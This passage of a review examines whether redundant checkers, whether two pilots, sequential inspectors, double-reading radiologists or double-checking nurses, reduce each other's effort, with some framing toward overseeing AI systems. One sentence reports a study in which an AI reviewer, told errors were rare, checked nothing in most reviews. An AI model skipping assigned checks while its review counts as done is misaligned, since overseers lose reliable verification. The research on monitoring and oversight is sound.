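Skitka and colleagues (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, tested whether two people are less likely than one to be misled by an automated aid. Skitka's report to NASA describes what appears to be the same experiment. The experiment used a simplified flight simulator and 144 students, working as 48 pairs and 48 one-person crews. The students had to keep a marker on a moving target, respond when the aircraft passed certain points on a map, and watch a set of gauges.

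An automated aid announced most events and told the crew what to do. It failed to announce six events that needed a response, and it gave six instructions that the instruments contradicted. Participants knew that the aid could be wrong and that the instruments were always right, but on average they missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Having a second crew member made no significant difference to either kind of error.

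If a lone participant misses about 1.85 events out of six, two people watching independently should miss only about 0.6. The crews showed almost none of that gain, a bigger loss than in the Berlin control room. But they differed from a parallel ensemble because the pilot made every button press, and the co-pilot had 75 multiplication problems to work through while helping to monitor. Both also saw the same aid and could have trusted it on the same occasions, which would be correlated error rather than lost effort. Cymek and colleagues point out that the experiment did not measure what each person looked at. Its results therefore can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

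Skitka also tested some simple remedies. Half of the crews saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction from the aid, and some participants were told in training that they must verify its instructions. Neither measure reduced errors. In a third type of training, participants learned about the two ways in which people over-rely on automation and how to avoid them. They followed 2.59 bad instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after the ordinary training, but missed just as many events that the aid did not announce. Perhaps this is because a wary person can question a bad instruction but will notice an unannounced event only if they are already looking.

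### Students, short sessions and small samples

The results of experiments on redundant monitoring are more consistent in the direction of the effect than in its size. All four Berlin papers report a drop in individual checking, but they come from the same research group, with overlapping authors and a similar simulation. There is less evidence comparing a whole team with one person, which is the comparison that matters most to someone designing an ensemble. That evidence comes from the small 2016 study, the two experiments from 2018 and Skitka's work with crews.

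Nearly all the participants whose background is known were students, with no experience of the job and little at stake. The 2016 group received 15 euros or course credit. A plant operator who might be hurt by a missed fault has a much stronger reason to check, and the collective effort model predicts less loafing when people value the outcome. There is some evidence that experience doesn't remove the problem. Skitka mentions a parallel NASA study in which professional pilots in two-person crews also over-relied on automation. That study had no one-person crews, however, so it can't show whether trained pairs make fewer of these errors than trained individuals.

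Other features of the laboratory probably make the effect look smaller than it is. People in an experiment know that someone is watching them, which suppresses loafing. In Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks*, Cymek calls the laboratory setting the main limitation of the group's later work with robots and says the next step is to test skilled workers in real workplaces. The researchers expect a much greater loss of motivation in long, routine shifts with little feedback. The widening gap in the 2016 experiment is consistent with this, though extrapolating from 48 minutes to an eight-hour shift is a big step.

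It is also unclear whether a machine partner has the same effect as a human one, which matters for people who review an AI system alongside AI monitors. *Lean back or lean in?* describes an experiment by Onnasch and Panayotidis (2020) in which people filled gift bags with cotton balls, once alone and once with either a person or a robot. They filled as many bags and made as few mistakes with either kind of partner as they did alone. Those who worked with the robot tended to report the least effort. Since the human partner caused no measurable loafing either, the task may have been too easy to loaf on in a six-minute trial, and the result is weak evidence about robots.

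## People who check after another person or a machine

When two people check one after the other, each has a different reason to relax. The first may expect the second to catch any missed errors, and the second may assume that few are left, perhaps because the first one's marks are on the page. Those marks also let the second person judge the first one's work. The theory of social loafing therefore predicts that both will ease off in a blinded check, where nobody sees what either person contributed. In an unblinded check, the first should work hard because a colleague will see the result, and the second should relax, especially if the first one's work is good. Nearly all the evidence in this section comes from people, though some of them were checking after a machine.

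### Double checks in the laboratory

In 1997 Conte and Jacobs had students look for 12 planted errors in a transcript. Some worked alone, and others believed that a fellow student, a faculty member or a computer was also checking it, either before or after them. Cymek (2024) reports in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* that people who checked after a highly reliable checker spent less time and missed more errors, but those who checked after a less reliable one did not.

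Cymek and Manzey (2022) ran two experiments on a simulated chemical production task. Participants did three jobs at once, including quality control, which they did either alone or as the first or second of two inspectors. In the blinded experiment, neither inspector loafed. In the unblinded one, second inspectors saw the ratings of a partner who made almost no mistakes. These second inspectors checked much less than people working alone, and the gap grew over time. They also missed more of the defects their partner had let through. First inspectors did not check less than people working alone.

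The second inspectors did less overall, because they did not put the effort they saved into the job that was theirs alone. People in the earlier parallel experiments, by contrast, might have been sensibly moving their attention to work that nobody else was covering. The pairs in both experiments still checked more chemicals and found more defects than one person did.

Cymek then tested whether the pattern holds when inspectors have only one job. Participants searched 320 images of visual noise, made to resemble mammograms, for the letter E while ignoring the letter F. The images stayed blurred except inside a small window that participants moved with the mouse, so the software could record how much of each image they uncovered. Only 10% of the images contained a target, and there were 36 targets in all. A coloured frame warned anyone who took longer than 36 seconds over a set of four images.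 Participants assigned to pairs were told that only the joint result would count, but nobody had a live partner. Cymek combined the results of first and second inspectors afterwards.

| Measure | Alone | First inspector | Second inspector | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded: image area searched | 89% | 89% | 87% | 98% |
| Blinded: targets found | 40% | 50% | 46% | 71% |
| Unblinded: image area searched | 89% | 91% | 87% | 98% |
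| Unblinded: seconds per image | 7.6 | 8.9 | 7.0 | 16.0 |
| Unblinded: targets found (last quarter only) | 36% | 44% | 34% | 67% |
| Unblinded: false alarms in 320 images | 1.6 | 3.8 | 0.4 | 4.3 |

The blinded experiment, with 60 people, again found no loafing in either position. Inspectors with a partner found slightly more targets than people alone, but the difference was not significant. Pairs found 71% of targets, slightly more than the 64% the reliability formula gives for two independent people at the solo rate. They also raised more false alarms than people alone, but only 3.0 compared with 1.6 across all 320 images.

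In the unblinded experiment, with 57 people, second inspectors saw red squares around the targets that their partner had supposedly found. The squares came from a script, which marked all 27 targets in the first three quarters of the session and none of the nine in the last quarter. First inspectors spent 17% longer on each image than people working alone, which just missed significance (p = .07). Second inspectors spent 8% less time than people working alone, which was not close to significant. First inspectors did take significantly longer than second inspectors (p = .007). About two thirds of that gap came from first inspectors taking longer than people working alone, and the rest from second inspectors taking less time.

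Second inspectors also raised fewer false alarms than people working alone, but did not find significantly fewer targets. That looks more like a higher threshold for reporting a target than like skimming. Practice could also explain it, since the script had shown them 27 correct examples of targets.

The experiment did not find loafing among second inspectors, but this is only weak evidence that they were immune to it. With 19 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only large effects. It also measured second inspectors' detections only in the last quarter, after the marks had stopped. In that quarter they searched as much of each image as before, or slightly more, while everyone else searched less. Some second inspectors had probably noticed that their partner was now missing things.

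The 67% for unblinded pairs is also partly artificial, because it combines the finds of real first inspectors with those of second inspectors who had seen no marks in that quarter. In a real pair, the second inspector would have seen the first one's marks and might have searched differently.

Cymek suspects that loafing was stronger in the chemical task because people had to do three jobs at once. The two tasks also used different marks. In the chemical task, an alert showed only that a product was deficient, so people had to go through every reading to verify it. In the image task, the mark was a square around a letter, which takes a second to confirm and makes the rest of the image easy to ignore. That difference would suggest more loafing with the images, so workload is a reasonable guess. Nobody has yet varied workload while holding everything else constant.

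### What a checker knows about the first inspector

Non-destructive testing means looking for flaws in a part without damaging it, for example with ultrasound. Bertović (2016), in *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, studied double checks of images from copper canisters designed to hold spent nuclear fuel. The participants were trainees, trainers and researchers in the field, so they had more at stake than the usual student participants.

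In the first experiment, 29 people evaluated the same 20 images twice, once believing they were working alone and once believing a colleague would repeat the task after them. They missed only about one of the 37 flaws either way, so any loafing would have been very hard to detect. They also made five or six errors when measuring the flaws, again with no significant difference between the two conditions. But because they saw the same images both times, they may have repeated what they did the first time.

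In the second experiment, 55 people checked a report sheet that an earlier inspector had supposedly filled in. Bertović told some of them that this inspector had many years of experience, and expected the reputation to make them careless. It had no measurable effect. The sheet left out three flaws, gave the wrong size for eight and listed two that did not exist, and participants evidently noticed, because they rated their own work above their partner's. (Cymek's later summary has the partner finding only 66% of the flaws. The sheet in fact listed about 92% of them, and two thirds is closer to the share of it that was free of errors.)

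Bertović interprets the result as social compensation, since the checkers missed fewer flaws than their partner and passed fewer false alarms. The experiment doesn't establish this, because it had no group that worked alone, and anyone who did an ordinary check of a faulty sheet would improve it. More usefully, the experiment found that direct experience of a partner's mistakes outweighed what people had heard about that partner. This fits the results from Conte and Jacobs and from Cymek and Manzey, whose second checkers relaxed when the earlier work really was good.

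Outside the laboratory, the second check is often less than a full inspection. German nuclear safety standards require two independent manual ultrasonic tests of the most critical components, one for the plant owner and one by an authorised inspector. Practitioners in other industries, however, told Bertović that a supervisor usually goes on site only if the first inspector has found a defect, and most of the time just reads the report sheet, which can't reveal a crack the first inspector missed. In a 1986 survey that Bertović cites, 66% of inspectors thought they were unlikely to find anything a previous inspector had missed. According to the collective effort model, someone with that belief has little reason to look hard.

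### When few faults are left to find

A second inspector may also flag fewer faults without relying on a colleague. If the first inspector removes most of the faults, the second works through a cleaner batch. In *The Two-Inspector Problem* (1986), Drury and colleagues call the result the fault rate effect, in which inspectors detect a smaller share of faults at each successive reinspection.

Signal detection theory can be used to estimate how large this effect could be in an inspector who reads just as carefully as before. Suppose a batch of 1,000 parts contains 10 faulty ones, and the first inspector repairs eight. The odds that a part is faulty have now fallen by a factor of five. To balance misses against false alarms in the same way as before, the second inspector should therefore require evidence five times as strong before flagging a part. At its higher threshold, the invented monitor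 from the start of this report has 80% detection and 10% false alarms. If its scores follow the two bell curves, making the same adjustment lowers detection to about 53% and false alarms to about 2%, and a manager who saw only the detection rate would probably suspect reduced effort.

Drury and colleagues used a model of this kind, which treated inspectors as cautious signal detectors, to compare ways of combining two inspectors. Two did better than one, as expected, but the method of combining them changed performance by only 5% to 10%. The model assumes that each inspector has the best possible balance of rewards and penalties, which few real inspectors have. Its results also can't show how hard people would try.

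People miss rare targets even when they work alone, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In breast screening, there are only 3 to 5 cancers per 1,000 women, and weapons in hand luggage are rarer still. Cymek's solo participants uncovered 89% of the image area but found only about 40% of the letters, though time pressure probably contributed. Airports counter the effect by projecting fake weapons into X-ray images so that screeners see threats more often. Rarity can also discourage people from looking at all, and at least one AI model reacts similarly. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer told that the error rate was 2% checked nothing in three out of four reviews.

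A second inspector has this problem when the faulty items the first inspector found are removed from the batch or visibly marked, because few faults are then left to find. If both inspectors examine the full batch without marks, both face the same share of faults.

### Checking after a robot

In the main experiment of *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch tested whether people also check less carefully after a machine has checked. They had 42 students search 320 images of circuit boards for scratches, cracked components and soldering faults. One group worked alone. The other believed that an industrial robot arm called Panda had inspected each board first, and saw red marks where it had supposedly found defects. The robot's inspection was staged, and the researchers had placed the marks in advance.

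For the first three quarters of the roughly 90-minute session, the robot marked every defect. In the last quarter, it marked 19 and left five unmarked. People working with the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five (66%), while people working alone found 4.2 (85%).

The two groups appeared to search equally hard. Both uncovered roughly 90% of the boards, and both sped up from about 19 seconds per image to about 11. Both said afterwards that they had put in a lot of effort and felt responsible for the task. The researchers conclude that people checking after the robot still uncovered the boards but paid less attention to what they saw. They compare this to airline pilots who look at a display without noticing that it shows the wrong mode.

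This explanation is plausible, but the data don't establish it. The researchers chose to track the mouse rather than the eyes, so nobody knows where people looked inside the sharp window. The statistical tests of search area and time also left out the last quarter, the only one in which the groups' detections could be compared. And the paper compares detections but not false alarms, so it can't rule out another explanation. After watching the robot get everything right, people may have examined the boards as closely as before but demanded stronger evidence before adding a mark of their own.

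The difference in detections is also less certain than it looks. The reported p-value of .029 fits a one-sided test, which tests only for a decline, while a two-sided test would give about .07.

Even with this loss, the combination worked well. Out of 96 defects, the robot missed five and its human partners then missed about 1.7 of those, while a person working alone missed roughly 19. If the partners had searched as well as people did alone, they would have missed about 0.8, so the drop in vigilance doubled the number of defects that got through, but from a very low level. When someone reviews after a good automated check, the result usually depends almost entirely on the machine, and the reviewer contributes only in a few cases that come late and without warning.

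### Reviewers who know that an AI is involved

A weaker feeling of being in charge might drive such effects. *Working with an Online Artificial Partner* (Le, Burke and Bayliss, 2026) reports two online experiments on this feeling, with 123 and 102 people. According to *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows* (Dolan, 2026), participants had to stop a growing shape before it turned red and they lost points. In some rounds, a virtual agent named Bobby could also stop it, but would step in only if the shape became dangerously large. This put participants in much the same position as a first inspector with a backup.

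Participants reported less control over the outcome when Bobby could act. When Bobby could only watch, their ratings matched those from working alone, so a face on the screen was not enough to lower them. But participants also perceived a short interval in the task as shorter when Bobby could act, which psychologists take as an indirect sign of a stronger sense of agency. Neither measure shows how carefully people would check something, and the experiments had no human partner for comparison.

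Studies that look more directly at people overseeing AI suggest that the AI's track record matters most. In *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams* (Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues, 2023), 239 people made criminal justice decisions with advice from an AI. Those who had first seen it make a run of correct decisions did poorly when it later made a mistake. A participant in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) described the same process: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another started verifying again after an AI cited an article that did not exist. Cymek's second inspectors may have reacted similarly when their partner's marks stopped appearing.

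*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) looked for this in records of people reviewing code that AI agents had written. Over time the reviewers approved more of it and wrote 28% fewer comments. The paper favours habituation over justified trust as the explanation, because reviewers with justified trust would approve more but keep inspecting as deeply. However, the number of comments is a poor measure of depth, because someone who reads every line will still find less to comment on if the code is improving.

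### Mammograms read twice

Breast screening offers a much larger test because second reading is routine. In Norway, two radiologists independently read each screening mammogram (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026, *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*).

*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* reports what a second reader added to cancer screening. Across 99,013 screens, the first reader's recalls found 616 cancers, and a blinded second reader's additional recalls found another 82. The second reader also recalled 530 more women who turned out not to have cancer, or six to seven for each extra cancer.

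The best comparison of blinded and unblinded reading is by Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*. They analysed 1.12 million screens from 43 centres in England, where the second reader was blinded in about a third of cases. If the two readers disagreed, a third reader or a group decided.

Seeing the first reader's decision seemed to influence the second reader only when that decision was to recall the woman. On a woman's first screen, if the first reader had recalled her, an unblinded second reader agreed 74.7% of the time and a blinded one 69.8%. If the first reader had not recalled her, the second reader did so in 2.3% of cases, whether blinded or not. If second readers relaxed because a colleague had already found nothing, the unblinded ones should have recalled fewer of these women, but the data show no sign of that. Cooper and colleagues'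 results look like deference to the first reader's recall rather than lost effort.

A recall that both readers support usually skips arbitration, so agreement between readers can lead to more recalls. Centres with unblinded reading recalled slightly more women after arbitration than centres with blinded reading (4.16% against 3.96%) but did not catch more cancers. Screening detected about 82% of cancers under either arrangement, counting those that appeared within the next three years.

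These figures come from records, not an experiment, so other differences between centres may explain part of them. First readers also recalled fewer women at the blinded centres, and copying can't explain this because first readers have no earlier verdict to copy. Cooper and colleagues suggest that such centres may have had more experienced staff or different patients, or that first readers act differently when a colleague will see their decision. The last possibility fits Cymek's unblinded experiment, in which first inspectors raised more false alarms than people working alone, though the difference was not significant.

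An earlier Dutch study, which Cooper and colleagues summarise, found a bigger benefit from blinding. Blinded double reading detected 83% of cancers and unblinded reading 76%, while false alarms rose only from 2.2% to 2.6% of screens, so J improved from about 0.73 to 0.80. That programme recalled every woman whom either reader flagged. When the Dutch researchers later simulated a third reader who settled disagreements, the gap shrank, with 76% of cancers detected with blinding and 73% without. Blinding is worth more when a single flag is enough for recall, because a third reader who throws out false alarms also loses some of the cancers that only one person spotted.

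In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025), radiologists knew which examinations an AI had tagged as normal before they read them. These made up more than half of the total, and radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on them, compared with 30 seconds on examinations the AI had left unclassified. Examinations tagged as normal are presumably easier to read, so the shorter times don't show that the radiologists were less diligent. The researchers could not time radiologists who worked without AI, so we can't tell how long the same examinations would otherwise have taken.

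The faster reading may also have been sensible. In a simulation where nobody read the examinations tagged as normal, screening still detected 16.7% more cancers than without AI. The remaining risk is missing the few cancers that the AI wrongly tags as normal, which correspond to the robot's five unmarked defects.

Others would use the AI as the second reader. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) simulated replacing the second reader in British screening with an AI, and estimated 17.7% more detections and 32% less reading time. The simulation used past mammograms, whose first readers expected a human colleague to follow, so it can't show whether they would read differently if they expected an AI instead.

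### When blinding protects effort

Hiding earlier verdicts from a second checker helps most when seeing them would teach the checker that the first person is almost always right. In Cymek and Manzey's experiments, second inspectors became less diligent only when they could see such verdicts. Hiding verdicts helps less when the earlier work is visibly flawed, because people keep checking anyway.

But blinding alone does not guarantee effort. The partners in the Berlin group's parallel experiments could not see each other's verdicts either, yet they checked about a quarter less than people working alone. It isn't clear why blinded inspectors in sequence did better. It may be because each case in the parallel task disappeared after five seconds, so people could skip it by doing nothing, whereas in the image task they had to move on from each set themselves. The groups were also small, so the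 difference could be due to chance.

Hiding a verdict also doesn't help if the second person can guess it. Inspectors in a small field often know one another, and someone who is called in only after a colleague has found a defect knows what to expect. Bertović advises against telling that person about the find. Blinding also doesn't make faults less rare, so a blinded reader of a nearly clean batch will still miss some.

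A fully blinded procedure can remove a source of effort, since Cymek's first inspectors seem to have worked harder when the next person would see their marks. To restore that effort, an organisation could hide the first verdict only until the second person has filed one, then show both people how they compare. The prospect of individual feedback restored effort in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, though the partners there checked at the same time rather than in sequence.

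## Double-checking of medicines in hospitals

For decades, hospitals have required two nurses to check certain medicines, and researchers have studied this in simulations and on real wards. Unlike the students who searched for the letter E, nurses are trained for the task and do it many times a day, and an error they miss can hurt a patient. All the evidence in this section comes from people, and much of it comes from children's wards, where nurses often have to calculate doses from body weight.

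### Independent and primed checks

Alsulami, Conroy and Choonara, in *Double checking the administration of medicines*, define a double check as a procedure in which two qualified professionals, usually nurses, independently check a medicine before the patient receives it. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, studied a children's hospital in Sydney whose policy spells out the steps. With the first nurse present, a second nurse verifies:

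1. the order for the medicine
2. that the dose suits the patient's weight
3. when the patient last had the drug
4. the drug itself and any liquid used to dilute it
5. the dose calculation
6. the prepared medicine, such as the amount in the syringe
7. the patient's identity

In an independent check, the nurses share none of these details before or during the check. In a primed check, the first nurse reveals at least one of them to the second.

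Suppose a child weighs 12 kg and is prescribed 15 mg of a drug per kilogram, but the first nurse misreads the weight as 21 kg and prepares 315 mg. In an independent check, the second nurse reads the chart, calculates 180 mg and sees that the syringe holds too much. In a primed check, the first nurse says something like "21 kilos, so 315 milligrams". The second nurse may carefully check the multiplication, find it correct and approve the overdose.

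An independent check is an imperfect form of blinded check, because the second nurse can see the syringe and usually knows who filled it. A primed check makes deference and shared errors more likely, even if the second nurse tries hard. A failed primed check is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the second nurse tried less hard.

### An early trial on geriatric wards

*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2020) describes an Australian trial from 1992 that compared single and double checking on three geriatric wards. Two wards used both methods, in opposite orders, and the third always double-checked. Over 46 weeks and 129,234 doses, nurses made 2.98 errors per 1,000 doses with single checking and 2.12 with double checking.

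The error rate was 29% lower with double-checking than with single checking. If the first nurses were equally careful under both methods, the second nurses stopped about three in ten of the errors that would otherwise have reached patients. By the trial's estimate, single checking would save 17 hours of nursing time per 1,000 doses, so double-checking took about 20 extra hours for each error it prevented.

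These figures are unreliable because the researchers relied on charts and incident reports, which miss most errors. When trained observers followed nurses in Sydney, they found roughly 70 errors per 100 doses among medicines that required a double check. Part of the large gap between that rate and the 1992 trial's comes from the Sydney study's broader definition of error and from medicines that were harder to give, but the 1992 researchers probably counted only a small fraction of the errors. Errors also fell on all three wards as the 1992 trial went on, perhaps because the nurses knew about it.

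### Planted errors in simulated wards

In simulations, researchers plant the errors themselves, so none go uncounted. Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, tested 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses on a simulated patient. Pairs who had to double-check caught the wrong dose 33% of the time, compared with 9% for pairs under a single-check rule. They caught the wrong drug every time, compared with 54% for the single-check pairs.

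Two nurses checking independently at those single-check rates should together catch about 17% of wrong doses and 79% of wrong drugs. The double-checking pairs caught more of both, whereas loafing would have made them catch fewer. But the drug that required a double check was insulin and the other was midazolam, a sedative, and nurses may be more careful with insulin. The counts are also very small, with seven pairs catching the wrong dose under one rule and two under the other.

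Independent checks caught both errors more often than primed ones. Some second nurses made things worse by rushing a first nurse who had doubts, or by giving false reassurance. This can do more harm than skipping the check, because the first nurse may dismiss a correct suspicion.

Westbrook, McMullan and colleagues (2026) report the strongest test so far in *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*. They ran 41 two-hour simulations with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. Each pair of nurses used both single checking and independent double checking, in random order, and there were 640 chances to detect an error in the medicines. The table also shows what two nurses would have caught together if each had worked as well as a nurse alone and they had missed errors independently.

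| Nurses | Single check | Independent double check | Two independent nurses at the single-check rate (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66% | 78% | 89% |
| Under five years' experience | 73% | 67% | 93% |
| Five years or more | 63% | 83% | 86% |

Double checking helped overall, although it added about five minutes per set of medicines. Experienced nurses achieved most of the possible improvement. Less experienced nurses did not improve, and the drop in their score from 73% to 67% could easily be due to chance.

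The trial also measured loafing by comparing how many errors nurses caught alone with how many they caught as the first checker of a pair. Early-career nurses caught 73% of errors alone, 26% more than as first checkers, which implies that they caught roughly 58% as first checkers. In Cymek's blinded image search, by contrast, first inspectors did not become less diligent.

Yet this loss of effort is too small to explain why early-career pairs did so badly. The break-even rate for two monitors who each catch 73% alone is 48%, well below 58%. Two nurses who each caught 58% independently would together catch 82%, but these pairs caught 67%. The second nurse apparently caught only about a fifth of the errors that the first had missed. Either second nurses slackened far more than first nurses did, or both nurses tended to find the same errors difficult. This calculation assumes that both nurses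 in each pair were inexperienced, and it would be less reliable if many had an experienced partner.

In the opinion article *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, Westbrook (2026) writes that nurses in this trial were 10% less likely to detect planted errors when working in pairs than when working alone. Pairs still caught more errors overall than single nurses did, so the 10% presumably describes each nurse's own performance as first checker. If both members of a pair lost 10% of their detections and missed errors independently, the pair would catch about 84% of the errors. By that estimate, reduced effort accounts for a little under half of the gap between the 89% that was possible and the 78% that pairs achieved.

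### Double checks on real wards

In their Sydney study, Westbrook and colleagues had observers follow 298 nurses on nine wards as they gave 5,140 doses. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observers' notes with the patients' charts to find errors.

Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of these doses. Nurses did an independent check for 36 of them (1%), a primed check for 92.5%, and an incomplete check or none for the other 6.5%. There were 72 errors per 100 double-checked doses and 71 per 100 of the rest. After adjustment for differences between patients, nurses and working conditions, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, but the data are consistent with anything from a 35% reduction to a 21% increase.

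The study found no evidence that mandatory primed checks help, though it can't rule out a modest benefit. It included only 36 independent checks, too few to test whether those work.

Optional checks had different results. Policy did not require a second nurse for 1,577 doses, mostly of safer medicines, but nurses asked for one for 416 of them. Those 416 doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 when one nurse checked, and the adjusted odds of an error were 29% lower. Only seven of the optional checks were independent, so a primed check can still be useful. A nurse who asks for help probably has a specific doubt, and the colleague then knows where to look. But these nurses may also have been more careful anyway, and statistical adjustment can't fully remove that difference.

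Other ward studies are weaker because they depend on staff to report errors. Konwinski, Steenland and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating independent double checks in the pediatric intensive care unit*, compared single checks with independent double checks over 40 months and almost 38,000 doses of high-risk medicines, and found no effect on reported errors. *Medication safety in acute care in Australia* describes a hospital that moved to single checking and recorded four errors in seven months, compared with five in the same months of the previous year, but these are too few to conclude much from.

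*Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units, shows how misleading such reports can be. Units that double-checked the preparation of only high-risk drugs had six times the odds of reporting five or more errors a year, compared with units that double-checked every drug. Units with no second check did not differ significantly from those that double-checked every drug. If second checks explained these results, the units without any should have had the highest odds. Differences in how readily staff report errors, or in how sick the babies are, seem more likely explanations.

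### What the systematic reviews add

Koyama and colleagues searched the literature up to October 2018, found 13 studies of double-checking, and rated three of them as good. One of these, an observational study of 1,058 doses in a Finnish hospital, found that double-checked doses had less than half the odds of an error. Another, the trial by Douglass and colleagues, found no significant difference in wrong doses. The third measured only how often nurses followed the procedure. None of the 13 studies measured harm to patients, and only three reported whether and how they separated independent checks from primed ones.

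The review also covers an American trial of insulin injections that counted errors differently in its two groups. Nurses who double-checked reported their own errors anonymously, while researchers searched the medical records for errors after single checks. Self-reports catch fewer errors than record searches, so the double-check group would have looked better even if the second check had prevented no errors.

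McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023), in *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*, looked for evidence in high-risk industries outside healthcare. They found nine studies: two in aviation, three on chemical manufacturing tasks, and four psychology experiments on proofreading and visual search. Two people did not detect errors better than one in any of them.

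The review adds less than it seems to because it largely reuses evidence from earlier sections. Its aviation and chemical studies probably include Skitka's flight simulator and some of the Berlin group's control-room experiments. "Not superior" can also mean that a study was too small to detect a benefit, as in the Berlin experiment with only 36 participants. The 2026 nursing trial was larger and did find a benefit. The nine studies suggest that a second person adds less than people expect, but they are weaker evidence that a second person adds nothing.

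### What nurses say about responsibility

Papers on double-checking often attribute weak results to diffusion of responsibility, but few measured it. Westbrook and colleagues offer it as one possible reason for their results in Sydney, but their observers recorded what nurses did, not how responsible the nurses felt. Koyama and colleagues take the idea from earlier qualitative research. The 2026 trial came closer to measuring it by recording reduced performance in pairs, though a nurse can make less effort without feeling less responsible.

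Schwappach, Taxis and Pfeiffer (2018), in *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, did ask nurses about it. Of the 274 who replied, from three Swiss hospitals:

- 49% agreed that a double check means sharing responsibility
- 15% said they sometimes relied too much on the second person
- 30% said some of their colleagues did
- 95% found it reassuring that a colleague would check dangerous drugs they had prepared
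- 66% said they were particularly vigilant when a drug required a double check, because it must be dangerous

The first of these answers is weak evidence of diffusion, because two nurses who both sign for a dose do share responsibility, and each may still feel fully answerable for it. The answers about relying too much on a partner are stronger evidence, and the true figure may be higher than 15%, since people tend to notice faults in colleagues that they don't admit in themselves. But two thirds reported increased vigilance, which would have the opposite effect. The survey did not compare anyone's answers with the errors they caught, so we can't tell from it which effect is stronger.

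Schwappach and colleagues also describe a hospital that abandoned double-checking. Its nurses had strongly opposed the change, but a year and a half later they said checking alone made them feel more accountable. This supports the idea that people feel less responsible when someone else also checks, though it doesn't show that the nurses made fewer errors when checking alone.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of 14 studies, that nurses in one focus group were more likely to double-check when they had less confidence in the other nurses. Laboratory inspectors behaved similarly when they could see that an earlier checker was making mistakes.

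### Workload, missing colleagues and form-filling

Many double checks fail for more ordinary reasons. In a British survey that Zhao and colleagues summarise, 85% of 48 children's nurses named interruptions as an obstacle, 83% named staff shortages and workload, and 65% said a second nurse was sometimes unavailable.

A neonatal unit in Malaysia retrained its staff and introduced a standard procedure after observers found gaps in how nurses gave medicines. A year later, the share of doses for which a second nurse checked the calculation had fallen from 79.3% to 4.7%. The researchers blamed the difficulty of finding a second nurse and a reluctance to interrupt busy colleagues. Because the missing checks never took place, the drop was a gap in coverage rather than a case of nurses checking less carefully.

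Workload explains skipped checks better than it explains ineffective ones. Nurses in Sydney completed more than 93% of the required double checks and still made as many errors as when one nurse checked. Time pressure could have contributed indirectly, since telling a colleague the answer is quicker than waiting while they work it out. *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly*, from ECRI, lists one study in which independent checks caught 95% of errors regardless of workload or time on shift.

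The checks also create some of the interruptions that nurses complain about. A third of the Swiss nurses felt distracted from their own work when a colleague called them over. Such an interruption may cause an error at another bedside, which a study of the double-checked dose would not count.

Staff can complete a double-check form after doing little checking. An American rehabilitation unit gave nurses training, posters and stickers to sign after they verified a colleague's insulin dose. Recorded double checks rose from 35% to 72% in about four weeks, but nobody measured whether the nurses caught more errors. A project at an American children's hospital was more informative. It raised two-person checks of infusion pump settings from zero to 90% and recorded four errors that staff corrected before the drug reached the patient.

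In *Opioid Room of Horrors* (Hannou, Nicorici and colleagues, 2025), 86 pairs of staff from a Swiss geriatric department prepared morphine and gave it to a mannequin in a room with planted errors and hazards. Assessors watched each pair and scored it on seven parts of a double check. The median pair completed one of the seven. Pairs checked the dose in 48% of cases, the patient's identity in 24%, the time in 12% and the route (for example, by mouth or by injection) in 9%.

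A busy ward can't explain this result. Both colleagues were in the room, and two assessors were watching them, which usually discourages loafing. Lack of knowledge may have contributed, since only 22% of participants rated their knowledge of the procedures as high before the session. The pairs had also prepared the drug together, so they may have seen little point in checking it again. Physicians, who made up more than a quarter of the pairs, did even worse, with a median of zero. The double check was incomplete, but Hannou and colleagues had no single-check group, so the result doesn't show that a second person was useless.

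### When nurses look and still miss the error

Even a nurse who checks the right item may approve a mistake. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, observers identified 29 errors that a double check could still have stopped, but all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the incorrect step and judged it correct. They may have been inattentive, but they may also have deferred to a colleague or made the same mistake. In the Swiss survey, 45% of nurses agreed that two people sometimes make the same error during a double check.

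Checkers are more likely to defer to a senior colleague. Zhao and colleagues found that junior nurses hesitated to ask senior nurses for a check, partly because they feared appearing to question the senior nurses' expertise. When the junior nurse is the second checker, the same fear could stop them from reporting an error they have noticed, even if they examined the medicine just as carefully.

Some errors occur too late for the check to catch. A nurse can prepare the right dose, pass the double check and then set the infusion pump to the wrong rate. In the resuscitation simulations, 17 of the deviations from correct procedure involved calculating an infusion rate or programming a pump, and 14 of these had major consequences. A study that counts errors made after the second check will make the check look ineffective even if it catches every earlier error.

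The wording of a checklist can matter as much as the motivation of the person using it. ECRI cites a simulation in which second nurses caught 15% of wrong-patient errors with an ordinary checklist and 80% with one that prompted them to verify the patient's identity. Diffusion of responsibility can't explain the difference, because both groups had a colleague to share it with. The plain instruction to "Verify" in Skitka's flight simulator had no such effect, perhaps because it didn't tell people what to look at.

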